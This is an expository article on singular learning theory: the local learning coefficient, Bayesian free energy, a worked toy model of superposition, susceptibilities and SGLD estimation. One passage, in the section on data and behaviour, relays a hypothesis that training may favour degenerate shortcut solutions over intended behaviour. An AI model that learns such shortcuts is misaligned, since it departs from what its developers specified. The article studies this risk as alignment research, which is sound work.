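# How training data shapes generalisation in neural networks: evidence from loss-landscape geometry and susceptibilities

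## Degenerate minima and what they predict about generalisation

Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs outside its training set. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. In a large network, many different settings of the weights reach the same low loss, but they can give different outputs on other inputs. For instance, the functions x and x + sin(πx) are equal at every integer but differ by 1 at x = ½. A network trained only on integers could compute either function with the same training loss.

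*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on AI alignment, starts from this underspecification. Alignment is the task of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what a human wants. The paper argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, so they determine a model's behaviour only indirectly, through whichever solution training finds.

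One research programme tries to explain generalisation through the shape of the loss around each solution. Much of this work comes from the research organisation Timaeus and the University of Melbourne. It uses singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades for models in which different weights can give the same function. Recent work in the programme shifts the training data slightly and measures how averages over nearby networks respond. This response is called the susceptibility. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) takes the idea from physics, where an experimenter applies a weak magnetic field to a material and uses the response to study its internal structure. A network's response depends on the geometry of its loss, so the first step is to define a precise measure of that geometry.

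### Loss, posterior and generalisation error

Let L_n(w) be the empirical loss, the average loss of the weights w over n training examples, and let L(w) be the population loss, the average over the distribution the examples come from. The loss on one example is the negative log of the probability the network gives to the correct output. This covers the usual classification loss and, if the noise is Gaussian, squared error. A minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves.

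Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights downhill in small steps and ends at one setting. Singular learning theory instead describes a learner that assigns a probability to every setting. It starts from a prior φ(w), a distribution over weights fixed before any data arrive, multiplies it by exp(−nβL_n(w)), and rescales the result to total 1, which gives the posterior. The inverse temperature β is set to 1 from here on, which corresponds to ordinary Bayesian inference.

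A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all the networks, weighted by the posterior. Its generalisation error is the expected loss of that averaged prediction on a new draw from the training distribution, minus the expected loss of the true probabilities.

Because weights vary continuously, any single setting has posterior probability zero, and only regions can have positive probability. A region's probability depends on its lowest loss and on how much of the region has a loss close to that, which is where degeneracy matters.

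### Measuring degeneracy by volume

A minimum is degenerate when some changes of the weights raise the loss more slowly than quadratically, or do not raise it at all. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turn this into a number. Take a minimum u of the population loss, and a ball of weights around it in which nothing has lower loss. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds L(u) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, the volume follows the law

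V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some positive constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m = 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ counts the extra bits it takes to specify the weights to half the tolerance. With a low λ the volume shrinks slowly: close to such a minimum, comparatively many weights do almost as well.

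Four losses are simple enough to work out by hand. Each has a minimum at zero, and the last is restricted to weights between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Weights within tolerance ε | V(ε) | V at ε = 0.0001 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | interval of half-width ε^(1/2) | 2ε^(1/2) | 0.02 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | interval of half-width ε^(1/4) | 2ε^(1/4) | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂² | disc of radius ε^(1/2) | πε | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |
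| w₁²w₂² | cross along the two axes | 4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | 0.22 | 1/2 | 2 |

The cross arises because w₂ can take any value when w₁ is close to zero, and vice versa. Along each arm, the permitted width is inversely proportional to the distance from the centre. Adding up those widths gives the logarithm, so m = 2.

When a loss is a product of even powers of the weights, the exponents give λ and m directly. A weight raised to the power 2k contributes the fraction 1/(2k); λ is the smallest of these fractions, and m is the number of weights that share it. Other losses need a change of coordinates first. For example, substituting w₁ = a and w₂ = ab turns w₁² + w₂² into a²(1 + b²) and stretches areas by a factor a. A stretching factor of a^h changes the fraction to (h + 1)/(2k), which here is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, in agreement with the table. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities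 guarantees that suitable coordinates always exist, which is also why λ is always rational, but finding them is hard. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) noted that nobody had calculated λ exactly for any deep nonlinear network, and that the nearest cases with known values were deep linear networks. For anything larger, researchers estimate λ from random samples of nearby weights.

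The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and the usual measure of curvature, can be identical at degenerate minima with different λ. When the loss is quadratic in all d directions, every minimum has λ = d/2, and minima differ only in the constant c, which depends on the Hessian. By contrast, the losses w⁴ and w⁸ both have second derivative zero at the origin, but λ is 1/4 for the first and 1/8 for the second. In two dimensions, w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ both have a Hessian full of zeros at the origin, but λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. Earlier accounts of flat minima relied on the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is minus infinity in all four degenerate examples. The underlying reason, which Watanabe gave in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007), is that no quadratic form approximates the log likelihood of a singular model.

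Curvature also depends on the units of the weights. If we measure a weight in units ten times smaller, the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight falls by a factor of a hundred, even though the network is the same. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC, by contrast, is unchanged by any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near u, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so it can affect c but not the exponent.

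Changing the data can change λ. For example, the model f(x) = w²x has one weight, w, and is trained with squared error on inputs whose mean square is 1. If the correct output is always 0, the loss is w⁴ and the minimum at w = 0 has λ = 1/4. If the correct output is x, the same model has loss (w² − 1)², which is approximately 4(w − 1)² near w = 1, so the minimum there has λ = 1/2. Real networks have some degeneracy whatever the data. In a network of rectified linear units, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. In a 2024 interview for episode 31 of AXRP, a podcast on alignment research, Daniel Murfet agrees that this symmetry alone would be a boring technicality. He says the theory is interesting because different regions of weight space have different symmetries, which reflect different ways of modelling the data.

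Writers often describe λ as a measure of complexity; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls it effective local complexity. This complexity is relative to a particular parametrisation. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity has λ = 1/2 and the lookup table has λ = 1/16, so the lookup table is simpler by this measure, because the model can implement it with hardly any precision in w. They call the example contrived, since the weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made programs. Their suspicion that λ may track a more intrinsic simplicity in neural networks remains a conjecture.

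### From volume to posterior odds

The free energy F_n(U) of a region U is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight before rescaling, in other words of the integral of φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) over U. Low free energy means high probability. A rough calculation shows where λ enters. Ignore the difference between L_n and L, and measure the loss from its value at the minimum. The integral then adds up exp(−nε) over thin shells of weights at height ε, and the exponential cuts the sum off at about ε = 1/n. What is left is roughly the volume of weights whose loss lies within 1/n of the minimum, and that volume is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. Minus its logarithm is λ log n. The full statement, which Watanabe proved for the whole weight space and Lau and colleagues adapted to a neighbourhood of u, is

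F_n(U) = nL_n(u) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + bounded terms.

It requires that no minimum in the neighbourhood with the same loss as u be more degenerate than u, that the prior be positive at u, and that the data satisfy a condition called relatively finite variance.

For a second minimum v with its own region V, subtracting the two free energies gives the posterior odds:

log [p(U)/p(V)] ≈ n[L_n(v) − L_n(u)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] log n.

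If the training losses are equal, the first bracket vanishes and the odds in favour of u are n^(λ(v)−λ(u)), up to a constant factor. With ten thousand examples, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the flatter well, shaped like w⁴, over one shaped like w². If the coefficients differ by 1.5, the odds with the same number of examples are a million to one. So the theory's answer to the opening problem, for a Bayesian learner, is that the posterior concentrates on the most degenerate of the solutions that fit equally well.

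When the losses differ, the two terms can favour different solutions. A difference in loss is weighted by n and a difference in λ only by log n, so a more degenerate solution with higher loss can hold most of the probability when n is small, but the solution with lower loss does once n is large enough. If v has the lower loss, the favoured solution changes from u to v when n/log n equals [λ(v) − λ(u)]/[L(u) − L(v)].

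### Pentagon against hexagon

The expansion holds in the limit of large n, so it may not accurately locate a changeover at a few hundred examples. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests this on a model small enough to analyse exactly. The toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, compresses six features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Each input has six entries, and only one, chosen at random, is non-zero, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W is a 2×6 matrix, and b is a list of six biases. Each column of W is a vector in the plane that represents one feature.

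Chen and colleagues prove that certain regular arrangements of the arrows are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, the sixth has length zero and a negative bias, and the network outputs zero for the sixth feature. In the 6-gon, all six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon. The 6-gon has lower loss (0.04819 against 0.06874) and is less degenerate. One can check its coefficient λ by counting parameters. The model has 12 + 6 = 18, and rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions in which the loss rises quadratically, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the 5-gon, the zero-length arrow (two parameters) and its bias (one) can also move slightly without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and gives λ = 14/2 = 7.

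With these values, the odds formula puts the changeover at n/log n = 1.5/0.02055 ≈ 73, or n ≈ 445. On the same leading terms, the odds favour the pentagon by about 46 to 1 at n = 200 and the hexagon by about 27,000 to 1 at n = 1,000.

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each n and classified the samples by the number of corners that the arrows span. The dominant shape changed from the pentagon to the hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700, later than the n = 445 that the leading-order formula predicts. They attribute the gap to a term that the formula drops. Their Gaussian prior penalises long arrows, and the hexagon's arrows are longer, which adds an extra 2.75 to its free energy and moves the predicted change to n = 601.

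The match is weaker evidence than it looks because it omits a factor of one half. Chen and colleagues define their probability model with the exponent −½‖x − f(x)‖², so the loss in the posterior should be half the squared error, but the losses they tabulate are the full squared error. The pentagon's tabulated loss of 0.06874 confirms this. Outputting zero for one feature in six adds one sixth of the mean squared size to the full squared error, which is 1/18, or about 0.0556, and accounts for most of that loss. With the half included, the leading terms put the changeover near n = 1,010, and the prior term moves it further away, to about 1,320. If the sampler used the density as they define it, other constants must lower the predicted changeover by a factor of two.

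The expansion omits constant terms that depend on how sharply the loss rises in the steep directions and how far the flat ones extend. The prior term for the pentagon is also only a lower bound, because its idle bias can be any negative number. The hexagon's three additional steep directions contribute −(3/2) log 2π, about −2.8, through the standard Gaussian integral, before counting their curvature. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constant terms are not well understood. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the switch and the order of magnitude of n, but does not confirm the formula to within a few per cent.

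No observed gradient descent run moved from the pentagon to the hexagon. The switch occurs in the posterior as the number of examples grows, and whether gradient descent follows the posterior is an empirical question.

### The λ/n theorem and its conditions

The coefficient also determines the size of a Bayesian learner's error. When the data grow from n to n + 1 examples, the free energy rises by exactly the loss of the Bayesian prediction on the new example. The nL_n term accounts for the loss that even the true probabilities would incur. The other leading term contributes λ log(n + 1) − λ log n, which is close to λ/n. Watanabe proved that the expected Bayes generalisation error equals λ/n plus terms that vanish faster than 1/n. He uses this result in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010), where he calls the coefficient by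 its algebraic name, the real log canonical threshold.

In this theorem λ is the global coefficient, the smallest LLC among the global minima of the population loss. If the minimum were quadratic in all d directions, the error would be d/(2n), the classical result in which each parameter adds 1/(2n). For a network with a million weights trained on a million examples, the error would be 0.5. If λ were 5,000 for the same network, the error would be 0.005. Large models can therefore generalise well, provided the function to be learned sits at a sufficiently degenerate minimum.

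Each condition of the theorem excludes something that a practitioner might want to apply it to.

The Bayes error is the error of a learner that averages its predictions over the posterior. Watanabe's 2007 paper distinguishes it from the Gibbs error, the error of a single network drawn from the posterior. The Gibbs error is on average at least as large as the Bayes error, and it depends on a second quantity besides λ. Neither error is that of a single network trained by gradient descent.

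The theorem assumes a large number of examples but does not specify how many are enough. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) calls Watanabe's theory inherently asymptotic, with technical conditions that one often has to verify after transforming the parameter space. The paper develops a version for a finite number of examples.

One assumption is that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the true probabilities. *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* (2024) describes relaxing this assumption by measuring error from the nearest model in the family, but this requires another condition, relatively finite variance. Part of this condition is that all optimal weights give the same predictions on the training distribution. It holds automatically under the first assumption, but Lau and colleagues write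 that it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data.

The theorem applies only to test data from the training distribution. This restriction matters most for the problem of equal losses. If two networks are both optimal, and all optimal weights give the same predictions on the training distribution, then the two can differ only on inputs that distribution never produces, which the theorem does not cover. The free energy formula still ranks the two networks by degeneracy, but a lower λ does not guarantee better out-of-distribution accuracy. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) identifies the assumption of independent draws from one distribution as the obstacle, and derives a different bound on prediction error that also holds out of distribution.

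Joar Skalse's objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* goes further, denying that the theory explains generalisation in neural networks at all. As Lau and colleagues report the argument, explaining a network's bias towards simple functions by a bias towards low λ is a tautology, because λ only records which functions the network's parametrisation makes easy. Lau and colleagues accept the point. An explanation would have to show that the functions people want networks to learn have low λ in the architectures people use, whereas the theorem takes λ as given. The objection doesn't affect the relation between λ and error, but it does mean that a solution's degeneracy is not grounds for inferring that it is simple and therefore likely to be right.

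### From data to behaviour: theorems and hypotheses

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues place these results in a longer chain, some steps of which have more support than others. Structure in the training data shapes the geometry of the loss landscape, which guides training towards some solutions. These solutions differ in their internal structure, meaning the algorithms and representations they contain, and this structure determines how the model generalises.

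The data shape the loss landscape by definition, because the loss is an average over the data. In the model w²x, for example, changing only the correct answers changes λ. But we don't yet have a general rule for which patterns in the data create which degeneracies. The exact coefficients that exist, such as those for the toy model's polygons, were calculated case by case.

For large n and under the conditions above, the landscape provably determines which regions the posterior concentrates on. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that this extends to ordinary training, with gradient descent finding weights that the posterior favours and later training steps corresponding to posteriors with more examples. They cite experiments consistent with this, but acknowledge that the weights gradient descent finds need not be the most probable ones.

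They draw a warning about alignment from this hypothesis. Suppose the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that the intended solution is the unique global minimum. A shortcut that complies on most training inputs has slightly higher loss, but if its λ is lower, the posterior will give it more probability until n/log n passes the threshold given earlier. Perfect specification therefore does not guarantee the intended behaviour at any finite amount of data. The mechanism is sound for a Bayesian learner, and the pentagon's lead at small n is an example of it. Applying it to AI systems also requires that gradient descent has the same bias and that undesirable shortcuts are more degenerate than the intended solutions. The second premise cannot be taken for granted, because in the lookup-table example the more degenerate solution is the one a person would call complicated.

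The authors also argue for the remaining steps, from geometry to internal structure and from internal structure to behaviour. The substantive claim in the last step is that researchers can identify parts of a network's organisation and use them to predict what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. This goes beyond the trivial fact that the weights determine the output on every input.

The LLC alone cannot always distinguish networks that represent different numbers of features. Chen and colleagues list a variant of the pentagon in which the sixth bias is positive, so the sixth output is 1/12 for every input. This variant and the hexagon both have an LLC of 8.5, although the variant represents five features and the hexagon six. Distinguishing them by their geometry requires measurements that respond to particular parts of the network and particular pieces of data.

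## How the posterior responds to a change in the training data

A susceptibility measures how fast the posterior average of an observable changes as examples from a probe distribution begin to replace some of the training data. The observable can single out one part of the network, and the probe distribution can single out one kind of data.

### A derivative that is also a covariance

Let q be the training distribution and q′ the probe distribution. For h between 0 and 1, the mixture

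q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

yields an example from q′ with probability h and an example from q otherwise. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities for neural networks with mixtures of this kind. Their q was the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and q′ was, for instance, legal text or code from GitHub. With h = 0.01, one example in a hundred comes from the probe data.

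The loss is an average over examples, so it mixes in the same proportions. If L′(w) is the average loss of the weights w on the probe distribution, the mixture has the loss

L^h(w) = L(w) + hΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w).

Write A(w) for the observable and ⟨A⟩_h for its average under the population posterior with L^h in place of L. The inverse temperature β, which equalled 1 in the theory so far, can now take other values. The population posterior depends on n and β only through their product, so nβ acts as an effective number of examples. The susceptibility is the derivative

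χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨A⟩_h/dh, at h = 0.

To compute it, write the average as a ratio N(h)/Z(h), where φ is the prior:

N(h) = ∫ A(w) exp(−nβL^h(w)) φ(w) dw,

Z(h) = ∫ exp(−nβL^h(w)) φ(w) dw.

Only the exponential depends on h, and differentiating it brings down a factor −nβΔL(w). At h = 0, therefore, (dN/dh)/Z equals −nβ⟨AΔL⟩ and (dZ/dh)/Z equals −nβ⟨ΔL⟩, where the angle brackets without a subscript mean averages under the original posterior. The quotient rule combines them:

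d⟨A⟩_h/dh = −nβ(⟨AΔL⟩ − ⟨A⟩⟨ΔL⟩).

The expression in parentheses is the covariance of A and ΔL. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov[A, ΔL].

Although the response is defined by a change of data, the covariance involves only the original posterior, so one can predict the response without training on the new data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain the identity using a sample of networks drawn from the posterior. Shifting the data multiplies each network's weight in the average by exp(−nβhΔL), up to rescaling. Networks with below-average ΔL gain weight and the others lose it. If the networks that gain weight also tend to have a high value of A, the average of A rises. If A and ΔL are uncorrelated, the average stays the same.

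Physicists call this identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Elliott and Murfet use the Ising model, a textbook model of a magnet, to show how much such covariances can reveal. Each site of a square grid has a spin of +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree. They divided a 20×20 grid into a left region, a top right region and a bottom right region, with a wall of missing sites between the two on the right. They then marked two spins in each region and used 20,000 random configurations near the critical temperature to estimate the covariance of each marked spin with the total spin of each region.

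Every marked spin covaried most with its own region, with values between about 25 and 41. For marked spins on the right, the covariance with the region across the wall was close to zero. On the left, the upper marked spin had a covariance of about 15 with the top right region and 3 with the bottom right, while the lower one had covariances of about 4 and 13. Someone who had never seen the grid could infer the wall from these 18 numbers. For neural networks, training examples replace the marked spins and parts of the network replace the regions.

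### Adding up the response from single examples

Let ℓ_z(w) be the loss on a single example z. The per-sample susceptibility is the response to a shift towards that example alone:

χ_z = −Cov[A, ℓ_z − L].

The probe loss L′ is the average of ℓ_z over q′, so ΔL is the average of ℓ_z − L over q′. Covariance is linear, which means that averages pass through it:

χ = ∫ q′(z) χ_z dz.

The response to any probe distribution is the average of the per-sample susceptibilities χ_z over that distribution. If 30 per cent of the probe data consists of one example and 70 per cent of another, the response is 0.3 times the first example's susceptibility plus 0.7 times the second's. The average over the training distribution q is zero, because shifting q towards itself changes nothing. A researcher who has computed χ_z for many examples can therefore work out the response to any mixture of them without sampling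 again. This additivity holds only to first order in h, so two large changes to the data can interact in ways that the sum leaves out.

### One weight, worked exactly

Suppose a model predicts the same number w for every example, and its loss is half the squared error. Suppose also that the training examples have mean a and the probe examples have mean b. Then L(w) = (w − a)²/2, plus a constant that doesn't affect the posterior. With a flat prior, the population posterior is a normal distribution with mean a and variance 1/(nβ).

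The mixture q_h has mean a + h(b − a), and its loss is again half the squared distance from its mean. So ⟨w⟩_h = a + h(b − a), and for the observable A = w

χ = (b − a)/(nβ).

With a = 0, b = 2 and nβ = 100, the susceptibility is 0.02. Computing it from the covariance gives the same answer. The two losses differ by ΔL = (a − b)w plus a constant, and the covariance of w with (a − b)w is (a − b) times the variance 1/(nβ). For a single example z, the susceptibility is (z − a)/(nβ), and averaging this over the probe data again gives (b − a)/(nβ).

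If the observable is instead the excess loss, L(w) − L(a), its covariance with ΔL is proportional to the third moment of a normal distribution about its mean, which is zero. The susceptibility is therefore exactly zero, because the loss is quadratic and the posterior is symmetric. A finite shift in the data still changes the average excess loss. With the same numbers and h = 0.1, the posterior mean moves from 0 to 0.2 and the average excess loss rises from 0.005 to 0.025. This rise is proportional to h², so its first derivative at h = 0 is zero.

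Degeneracy affects the size of the response by changing the posterior variance. At nβ = 100, the variance of w is 0.01 for the loss w²/2 and about 0.068 for the loss w⁴/4. Adding the same tilt, ΔL = −2w, to both losses gives a response in w of 0.02 at the quadratic minimum and about 0.14 at the degenerate one. The ratio between the responses grows with more data, because the variance falls as 1/(nβ) in the quadratic case but only as 1/√(nβ) in the quartic case. At nβ = 10,000, the response at the degenerate minimum is 68 times as large.

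### Influence functions and the response of the loss

Statisticians had a formula for the effect of a small change in the data long before susceptibilities. At a non-degenerate minimum with Hessian H, adding hΔL to the loss moves the minimum by −hH⁻¹∇ΔL, to first order. Multiplying that displacement by the gradient of the observable, and dividing by h, gives the influence function, which Hampel introduced in 1974:

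−∇A · H⁻¹∇ΔL.

Elliott and Murfet show that at such a minimum the susceptibility equals the influence function divided by nβ, plus terms of order 1/(nβ)². In the example above, the curvature is 1, the slope of A is 1 and the slope of ΔL is −2, so the influence function is 2. Dividing it by nβ = 100 recovers the susceptibility of 0.02.

The influence function is a sum over the principal axes of the Hessian. Each axis contributes the product of the two slopes along it, divided by the curvature, so an axis with a hundredth of the curvature contributes a hundred times as much for the same slopes. If the curvature along any axis is zero, H⁻¹ doesn't exist and the formula fails, but the covariance still exists and one can estimate it by sampling. This is the main argument for using covariances instead of influence functions in neural networks, where minima are usually degenerate.

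The influence function is also silent about the most important observable here. The excess loss has zero gradient at its own minimum, so the leading term vanishes and the response begins at order 1/(nβ)². With one weight, their result reduces to

χ ≈ [1 − k′/k + gT/k²] / (2(nβ)²),

where k and T are the second and third derivatives of the training loss at the minimum, and k′ and g are the second and first derivatives of the probe loss there. The table gives the response of the excess loss at nβ = 100 for four cases, with constants left out of ΔL. The formula covers the first three. The last is degenerate, so it needs a direct calculation of the covariance.

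| Training loss | ΔL | Response of the excess loss | Origin of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| w²/2 | −2w | 0 | none |
| w²/2 | w² | −0.0001 | probe loss has three times the curvature |
| w²/2 + w³/6 + w⁴/24 | −2w | about −0.0001 | training loss is steeper on one side |
| w⁴ | −2w² | 0.00034 | degenerate minimum |

The average excess loss multiplied by nβ estimates the LLC, as explained below. Elliott and Murfet conclude that the LLC of a model with an exactly quadratic loss doesn't respond to the data at leading order. They therefore treat the structured responses that Baker and colleagues found in a small language model as direct evidence of cubic terms. But the table shows that a difference in curvature between probe and training data produces the same −0.0001 with no cubic term, so structured responses alone don't establish that cubic terms are present. Elliott and Murfet set the curvature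 term aside because it averages to zero over the training distribution, but it varies between examples and may not average to zero over a probe distribution.

Baker and colleagues call the response of the loss a kind of "rate of change" of the LLC, but this phrase can mislead because the observable remains the original loss while the posterior moves. For example, if the probe loss has three times the curvature of the original loss, the mixture's loss is still quadratic, so its LLC stays at 1/2, but the response is not zero.

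The degenerate case uses the model w²x from the previous section, with training data whose correct output is 0 and probe data whose correct output is x. The mixture has the loss w⁴ − 2hw² plus a constant. For any positive h, however small, this loss has two quadratic minima at w = ±√h, so the coefficient jumps from 1/4 to 1/2 and has no derivative at h = 0. At a finite nβ, however, the posterior average changes smoothly, so a susceptibility can detect the change in degeneracy. The average excess loss times nβ starts at 0.25 and rises by about 3.4 per unit of h.

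### Losses on single examples as observables

If the observable is the loss on one example z₂ and the shift is towards another example z₁, the susceptibility measures how extra weight on z₁ changes the expected loss on z₂. Kreer and colleagues introduced this quantity for neural networks in 2025 as the Bayesian influence function. Its derivation works with a finite training set from the start. Give each training example i a weight ρ_i in the exponent of the posterior, so that the ordinary posterior has every ρ_i = 1. The same quotient rule as before gives

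d⟨A⟩/dρ_i = −β Cov[A, ℓ_i],

with the covariance under the posterior for the empirical loss. Elliott and Murfet stress that this formula is exact. It requires no large-n limit, no invertible Hessian, and no setting of the weights that reproduces the true probabilities. Gustafson had derived the general form in 1996 for Bayesian statistics. If the changes to the weights must cancel out, so that the total stays at n, one can replace ℓ_i by ℓ_i − L_n without changing the result, and the covariance becomes the empirical version of a per-sample susceptibility.

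The derivative is exact, but deleting an example changes ρ_i from 1 to 0, and the derivative gives only a linear estimate of the effect of this change.

The loss kernel, which Adam and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the covariance between the losses on two examples, without the minus sign used in the susceptibility. Its definition also subtracts each loss's value at the trained weights, but this value is constant and does not affect the covariance. In the one-weight model with training mean 0, and with L subtracted from each loss, the covariance for examples z₁ and z₂ is z₁z₂/(nβ). It is positive for examples on the same side of the mean, since moving w towards one also moves it towards the other. For the examples 1 and 2 at nβ = 100, the covariance is 0.02 and the corresponding susceptibility is −0.02, so extra weight on either example lowers the expected loss on the other. For the examples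 1 and −2, the covariance is −0.02 and the susceptibility is 0.02.

A table of these values groups examples by the weight changes that affect them, without a list of features chosen in advance. Finding where in the network the shared dependence lies requires a different observable.

### One component at a time

A component is a subset of the weights, such as an attention head, which in a language model moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Baker and colleagues use an observable for each component, defined as the excess loss with every weight outside the component frozen at its trained value. The average of this observable, times nβ, estimates an LLC for the component alone. The observable's per-sample susceptibilities indicate which examples affect the geometry of the loss in that component. The susceptibility matrix has one row for each component and one column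 for each example.

Baker and colleagues also propose an interpretation of the susceptibilities' signs, after subtracting each component's mean over all examples. If the changes to a head's weights that raise the loss on a particular word also tend to raise the overall loss, the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, and they say the head expresses the prediction of that word. If changes that make the word more likely tend to raise the overall loss, the susceptibility is positive, and they say the head suppresses the word. Both terms refer only to the sign of the covariance. A preliminary comparison with neurons that directly raise or lower the probabilities of words showed no simple relation, so a negative susceptibility does not establish that a head mechanically promotes the word.

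Freezing the weights outside a component makes the covariance harder to estimate. The definition restricts the observable to the slice of weight space where only the component varies, but the baseline is an average over the full posterior, so estimation needs one set of samples with the outside weights frozen and another with all weights free. It also involves an unknown factor, the posterior density on the slice, which differs between components but is the same for every example.

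Researchers remove the unknown factor by standardising the matrix. In the procedure that Elliott and Murfet describe, they first subtract each component's mean over the examples and divide by its standard deviation. The division cancels the factor because the factor multiplies every entry for that component. They then subtract each example's mean over the components, which removes any response that all components share. Standardisation also removes real differences in size between components. The standardised matrix can therefore show that one head responds more to code than to legal text, but not that it responds more strongly overall than another head does.

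The matrix before standardisation holds the derivatives of the posterior averages with respect to the data, apart from the factor nβ. Patterning works backwards from a desired change in the averages to a change in the data.

### Sampling near a trained network

All of these quantities require averages over a posterior, but the full posterior of a large network may cover many separate regions, of which training found only one. Researchers therefore use a local posterior around the trained weights w*:

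p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The added term is a pull towards w*, and γ is the localisation strength.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, draws approximate samples from this distribution. Starting at w*, it repeats the update

w_(t+1) = w_t − (s/2)[nβ∇L_m(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + noise.

Here s is the step size, L_m is the loss on a small random batch of training data, and the noise is normal with mean zero and variance s for each weight. The gradient pushes the network back towards low loss, and the noise keeps it from settling. To sample a single component, researchers update only that component's weights. They discard the early steps and treat the remaining ones as the cloud of networks in Wang and colleagues' picture. The susceptibility estimator is minus the sample covariance between the observable and ℓ_z − L_n over that cloud. One run is enough for all the examples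 if researchers evaluate the loss on each example at each sampled network.

The same samples yield the LLC estimator,

λ̂ = nβ(⟨L_n⟩ − L_n(w*)).

The volume law of the previous section explains why nβ times the average excess loss estimates λ. When m = 1 and the loss is measured from its minimum, the total posterior weight near a minimum is proportional to (nβ)^(−λ). The average excess loss is minus the derivative of the logarithm of this weight with respect to nβ, which equals λ/(nβ). At nβ = 100, the average excess loss is 0.005 for w²/2 and 0.0025 for w⁴/4, so the estimates are 0.5 and 0.25, which match the exact coefficients.

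Convergence is slow when m is larger than 1. For the cross-shaped minimum w₁²w₂², where λ = 1/2 and m = 2, exact averages with a flat prior on the square between −1 and 1 give 0.35 at nβ = 100 and only 0.44 at nβ = 1,000,000. A better sampler would not remove this error, because it comes from nβ being finite.

Step size, localisation strength and nβ each introduce errors of their own. One weight is again enough to show them.

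A large step size makes the samples spread too widely. For the loss w²/2 at nβ = 100, with exact gradients and no pull, the variance of SGLD samples settles at 0.01/(1 − 25s). With s = 0.01 this is a third too high and the LLC estimate is 0.67 instead of 0.5, and at s = 0.04 the samples diverge. With s = 0.0004 the error is only 1 per cent, but each step shrinks the distance from the minimum by just 2 per cent, so the chain takes about 50 steps to become nearly independent of its earlier position. In a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, it takes about 5,000. A network has both steep and flat directions. The steepest direction sets the largest safe step, and at that step size the flattest direction, where the response is strongest, takes the longest to explore. Random batches add further noise to the gradient.

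The pull towards w* affects degenerate directions most. At nβ = 100, setting γ = 10 lowers the LLC estimate for w²/2 by 9 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.45, and the estimate for w⁴/4 by 47 per cent, from 0.25 to 0.13. The drop is larger for w⁴/4 because the quadratic pull is stronger than the quartic loss near the minimum. The estimate for w⁴/4 is still the lower of the two, but the ratio between them nearly doubles. Without any pull, however, the samples can drift along a flat direction into a region unrelated to the trained network.

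A larger nβ brings the averages closer to the limit where geometry dominates, but makes the response harder to distinguish from sampling noise. Estimating the value of −0.0001 from the asymmetric minimum with a standard error half that size requires roughly 4,000 independent samples at nβ = 100 and roughly 40,000 at nβ = 1,000. The response of w itself is 0.02 at nβ = 100, and about 200 independent samples estimate it with a standard error of 10 per cent. Successive SGLD samples are correlated, so actual runs must be longer.

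### When the estimator converges

The estimator samples from a posterior for the empirical loss, whereas the definition uses the population loss. The one-weight model shows when the difference matters. The population posterior is centred on the true mean a and has width 1/√(nβ). The empirical posterior is centred on the mean of the n training examples, which typically differs from a by about 1/√n if the data have variance 1. The error as a fraction of the width is therefore about √β. At β = 1, the empirical posterior is typically off-centre by about one standard deviation, however large n is. β must go to zero for the error to become negligible relative to the width, and nβ must go to infinity for the posterior to become narrow. Watanabe's choice β = 1/log n, from his method for estimating the free energy, satisfies both conditions. With a million examples, it makes the error about a quarter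 of the width.

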